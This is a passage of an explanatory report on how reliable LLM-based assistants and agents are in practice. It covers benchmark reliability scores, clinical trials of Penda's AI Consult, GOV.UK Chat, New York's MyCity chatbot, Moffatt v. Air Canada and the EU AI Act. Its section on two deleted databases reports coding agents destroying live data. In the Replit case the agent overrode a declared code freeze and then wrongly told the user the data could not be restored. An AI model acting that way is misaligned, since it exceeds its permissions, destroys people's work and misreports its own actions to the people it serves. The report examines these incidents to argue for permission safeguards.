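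They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs they reworded the requests, changed the format of the tools' data, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent. After each task, they had the model rate its confidence in the result. From all this they calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | High if the agent |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Has similar outcomes, actions and costs each time |
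| Robustness | Succeeds about as often after rewording, format changes and faults |
| Predictability | Gives confidence ratings that match its results |

Overall reliability is the average of the three. It rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Most models handled failed tool calls and changed formats well, but many did worse when the request was reworded, especially on GAIA.

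GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 67.7 per cent on the 26 airline tasks, but its pass^5, the share of tasks it passed in all five runs, was between 31 and 54 per cent. This range can be worked out from its consistency score. An older edition of the consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, so the score equals the share of tasks that ended the same way all five times, which was 14 of the 26. Given the average, the model must have passed between 8 and 14 tasks in all five runs.

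However, the slow rise in overall reliability does not mean that customers gained little from newer models. The researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so their corrected formula for the consistency of outcomes on a task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. If a new model raises the success rate on a task from 30 to 70 per cent, its consistency stays at 0.16, but its pass^5 on that task rises from 0.2 to about 17 per cent. In the tracker's table, the least accurate agent completes 16.7 per cent of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate one, which completes 80 per cent.

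The overall score also includes measures that may not matter to a university, such as whether the agent uses the same number of tokens each time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective and that other wrappers could give different results. They call their findings tentative in a post about the study, AI as Normal Technology's *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*. The claim that accuracy has improved faster than consistency seems well supported for these two tests, but a customer would learn more from pass^k about whether an assistant is ready for use.

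The university's travel claims resemble the airline tasks, where reliability improved, more than they resemble GAIA. But every model's most common rule violation in those tasks was an incorrect charge or refund. The newest models broke rules much less often, and most of their violations were not severe. A language model judged the violations, so the exact rates are uncertain. The results still support taking the amount from the receipt record rather than from the model's output.

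If an assistant gave low confidence ratings to most of the 19 claims it got wrong, the finance office could review only the claims with low ratings. For most models in the airline tests, this would have worked no better than choosing at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Princeton HAL's page for GPT-5.2 shows a somewhat better result, with a successful run receiving a higher rating than a failed one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That may be enough to decide which claims a person reviews first, but many faulty claims would still receive high ratings. The wrapper therefore has to detect errors mainly by comparing the model's output with the receipt, the amount and the status in the database.

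## Results and failures in institutions

Tests with simulated customers leave out conditions of real use, such as night shifts, slow networks and the risk of losing money because of a wrong answer. A few institutions, including the British government and a chain of clinics in Kenya, have published evaluations of wrappers in real use. Other deployments are known mainly because they failed in public.

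### AI Consult in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes for mistakes during the visit.

The wrapper is part of Penda's electronic medical record. When an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on, code sends the notes so far to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The prompt adds a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. For red, the code opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still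 decides what to do about the warning.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the decision-support tool with 49 who did not, assigned at random within each of 15 clinics. The two groups' visits add up to 39,579, although the abstract gives 39,849. To assess the care, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

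Clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7 per cent fewer treatment errors. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. The two treatment figures imply that about 49 per cent of visits with the tool still had a treatment error, compared with about 57 per cent without it.

The physicians rated what the clinicians had written, not the patients' outcomes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can raise such ratings without changing the treatment. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of the tool group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians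 and took part in the analysis.

This study comes close to changing the wrapper while keeping the model the same, which few field studies do. In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3 per cent, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda's staff then watched clinicians at work and found that many simultaneous requests had slowed the replies, so advice often arrived after the decision. Programmers cut the average reply time to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the prompts, appointed an experienced user in each clinic to coach colleagues, and sent clinicians their own scores for acting on red warnings. The 12.7 per cent reduction comes from the following seven weeks. The two confidence intervals overlap and Penda changed several things at once, so the study can't show how much each change contributed.

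Penda could measure the clinicians' response because AI Consult also ran in "shadow mode" for the comparison group, storing the model's warnings without displaying them. At first, about 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. The rate later fell to 20 per cent for clinicians who received the warnings and stayed at about 40 per cent for those who did not. Before launching a travel-claims assistant, a university could run it in shadow mode on real claims and compare its output with the finance office's decisions.

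Before Penda used language models, it built decision trees for common conditions into its medical record. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40 to over 90 per cent, although Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. Penda added a model because the trees covered too few situations, but some of AI Consult's rules could still have been ordinary code. For instance, Penda put examples in the prompt to teach the model to give a red warning for missing vital signs, but a program can detect an empty blood-pressure field every time.

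### A randomised trial of patients' outcomes

A second evaluation, a randomised trial of AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, measured what happened to patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

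| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Visits analysed | 39,579, of which physicians rated a sample | 9,347 |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Main measure | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 12.7% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and individual scores | No additional incentives |
| Funding | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

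Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585.

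The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 to 1 per cent, but probably not a smaller improvement. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which rules out a large benefit but does not show that there is no benefit. The trial started four days after the 2025 study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult shortly before. If they had learned from its warnings, as the earlier study suggests, the measured difference would be smaller than the tool's real effect.

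Clinicians may also have limited the benefit by not fully following the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Unlike people in the automation-bias studies, who accepted wrong advice, clinicians at Penda often failed to act fully on good advice, even though code had forced them to acknowledge it.

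The tool did improve the notes, as in the first study. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by an estimated $0.15. However, the researchers planned this comparison only after the trial and left out the other costs of running the system. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harm.

Averages can also hide important individual cases. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult led her to refer an infant she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist then confirmed that the infant had a heart defect. The trial could not establish how often this happens.

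OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. The clinics had regular audits and better records than many others, so the results may not carry over to clinics that lack these. Even at Penda, a configuration error gave some of the comparison group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits before staff corrected it.

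### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using guidance from the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) began developing it with a prototype in July 2023 and later invited 1,000 people to a private pilot (GDS, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). GDS made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and announced the launch on 14 May (GDS, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

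The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the wrapper around the chatbot's language model. Software first removes outdated pages and pages with personal information from the collection, then splits the rest into passages that keep their headings. The search ranks passages by meaning and document type, so that current guidance comes first. A model sorts each question into fixed categories, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer. One filter checks the question before the model answers, and another checks the answer. The model receives and returns data in a fixed JSON layout and must cite the pages it used.

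The Government Digital Service tested versions of GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots. On the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the app, 641 people asked 2,670 over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest test to 90 per cent. The chatbot now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent applies only to questions that received an answer, about 79 per cent of questions within its scope get an accurate one.

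The rise in accuracy doesn't measure the value of the wrapper, because GDS also changed the model during this period. The two pilots had no comparison group that used only ordinary search, so they can't show how many people would have found the answer anyway. Users said the chatbot saved them time, and 73 per cent in a follow-up survey found it useful. If this figure comes from the 45 survey responses that GDS lists for the app pilot, the true share could be from about 59 to 84 per cent.

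GDS counted 508 attempts to get the chatbot to produce inappropriate or harmful replies and reports that its filters stopped all of them. By the calculation used earlier for runs without an error, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent on similar attempts. But GDS could count only the attempts it recognised, so a successful attack that nobody noticed would be missing from these figures.

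The filters also make the service slower. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and users in tests were more satisfied with faster answers. GDS could display the answer as the model generates it, but would first have to redesign some of the filters, because those that need the complete answer would run only after users had read part of it.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Lloyd of Effra (2026) said that user testing and independent evaluation both inform the assessment of the chatbot. The published accuracy figures come from GDS itself, but they are more informative than most organisations' figures because GDS describes its samples and methods and admits that one answer in ten falls short. Many of those answers covered only part of the question. The chatbot cannot change any records, so a wrong answer causes harm only if someone relies on it.

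### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a similar service for business owners in autumn 2023, on Microsoft's cloud platform. In early 2024, reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it questions about the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot replied that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, all of which were illegal. It also failed to state the minimum wage.

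These wrong answers are well documented, but the reporters tested the chatbot from outside and could not tell whether the search had missed the right rule or the model had misread it. Either way, checking replies against the city's rules should have caught some of the errors, as should testing the chatbot on questions the city's lawyers had answered. The questions about tips and cash were ordinary ones for a small business, not attempts to trick the system.

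City officials kept the chatbot running after the first report. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, as saying of a Canadian lawsuit over a chatbot's wrong answer, "That can't happen to government." The city added a notice warning users that answers might be wrong and should not be treated as legal or professional advice, but the notice did not help them tell which answers were wrong. The city also improved some answers and seems to have restricted the questions the chatbot would take.

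A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Mamdani put its cost at about half a million dollars, close to the nearly $600,000 reportedly spent on building its foundations. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a wider overhaul of the city's digital services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had spent $100 million on MyCity and managed it poorly. That finding is about the whole programme and does not explain the chatbot's errors.

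MyCity and GOV.UK Chat had similar tasks, and GOV.UK Chat may have done better because GDS tested it for longer. But the two chatbots used different models, explained different rules and had different examiners, and no one has put the same questions to both. Such cases also can't show how often government chatbots fail, because reporters had a reason to publish MyCity's mistakes, while correct answers don't make news and offices rarely publish reports on bad pilots they quietly end.

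### Two deleted databases

Wrappers that can change data have caused a different kind of failure. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable.

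The rest of the story comes from Lemkin's posts. He wrote that the agent had ignored his "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied in part that it had panicked and broken his instructions, but that is model output, not a record of what happened. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. The Stack (2025) quotes Replit's documentation, which stated that a rollback also reverses database changes.

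The missing layer was a permission rule. If the freeze had been a setting in the database, the agent's command would have returned an error. Masad's response supports this reading, since he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. If each database has its own password, an agent working on the development database cannot delete the production one, whatever text it generates.

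A similar accident hit PocketOS, a small company that supplies software to car rental firms, in April 2026. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates it to 24 April. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it publicly the next day, and press reports rely mainly on his account. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, to delete the storage holding PocketOS's live database at its cloud provider, Railway.

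Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). By his account, at least three protections were missing:

- The token had broad permissions, so an agent that was working on the test copy could also reach the live system.
- Railway's API deleted the storage after a single call, without asking for confirmation.
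- The backups were on the same storage as the live data, so the same call deleted both.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion affected months of customer data at PocketOS, which had to start rebuilding records by hand.

Any one of these protections could have prevented the accident or made it much less serious, and none depends on a better model. They would also have helped if a tired employee had typed the command. The confirmation would have to come from a person through a separate channel, like a manager's approval of a travel claim, because the model could itself generate a second call with the word "confirm". The deletion took nine seconds, so someone only watching the agent's activity would hardly have had time to stop it.

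Under least privilege, the university's submitClaim account could add claims but not delete them, and no assistant could reach the backups. The university should also search its code and configuration files for old tokens that would let an agent bypass the permission rules.

### Who pays for a wrong answer: Moffatt v. Air Canada

The lawsuit that Kim mentioned concerned an answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to the airline's policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for a refund within days and did not get one.

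Neither side disputed what the chatbot had written, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee had admitted by email that the words were misleading. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) notes that the airline provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so it may have used pre-written replies instead of a language model. The case therefore provides little evidence about how reliable language models are, but its reasoning about responsibility does not depend on the technology.

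Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements in Canadian law. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found all of them:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was inaccurate.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
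5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

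The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or how Moffatt could have known which part was right. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

A source check would probably have caught this error, because the reply contradicted the page it linked to. A simpler fix would have been for the chatbot to display the policy's wording in response to questions about refunds.

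The tribunal did not decide whether a clear warning would have protected Air Canada. The airline mentioned terms in its contract with passengers but never submitted them, so the tribunal could not assess them. An organisation that displays "check important information" next to its chatbot therefore can't treat the case as approval of that approach. The tribunal's reasoning about double-checking counts against an organisation if it is selling something and its customers have no practical way to tell which answers are wrong.

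*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), a commentary by a Canadian technology lawyer, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* expresses doubt that a small-claims tribunal will settle the law on AI and corporate liability. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline submitted little evidence. A higher court with a better-prepared defendant could reason differently. But an organization that uses a hosted model should not expect to escape responsibility because another company runs the model. Moffatt had dealt only with Air Canada, and who had supplied the chatbot played no part in the decision.

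### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role, and these apply before anything goes wrong. Suppose a university in Dublin builds the travel-claims assistant on OpenAI's API, puts its own name on it and has its staff use it.

| Role | Who holds it here | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | OpenAI | Document the model, give builders the information they need, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content |
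| Provider of an AI system | The university, because it built the assistant and put it into service under its own name | Make sure users know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; many further duties if the system is high-risk |
| Deployer | The university, because it uses the assistant in its work | If the system is high-risk, follow its instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months |

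One organisation can therefore be both provider and deployer. If the university instead bought a finished assistant from a software company and used it as intended, the company would be the system's provider and the university only its deployer.

How much the Act requires depends mostly on whether the system is high-risk, which depends mainly on its purpose. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, evaluate employees, assess students or decide who is eligible for public benefits. An assistant that only checks receipts and files travel claims probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the university also used its records to evaluate employees' performance. The provider would then need a risk-management system, technical documentation, automatic logs, a design that allows human oversight, and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

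Under Article 25, a customer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that someone else built, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case matters most for people who configure general products. If a university's personnel office set up ChatGPT to rank job applicants, it could take on the provider's duties without writing any code. OpenAI would have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The office would also need records that the builder of a custom GPT cannot obtain alone, as the comparison of logs showed.

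Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws. A tool like AI Consult could fall into the second group in Europe if it counted as a medical device. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

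Under the Act, authorities can fine organisations that neglect these duties, but whether a customer in Moffatt's position gets a refund still depends on each country's contract and liability law.
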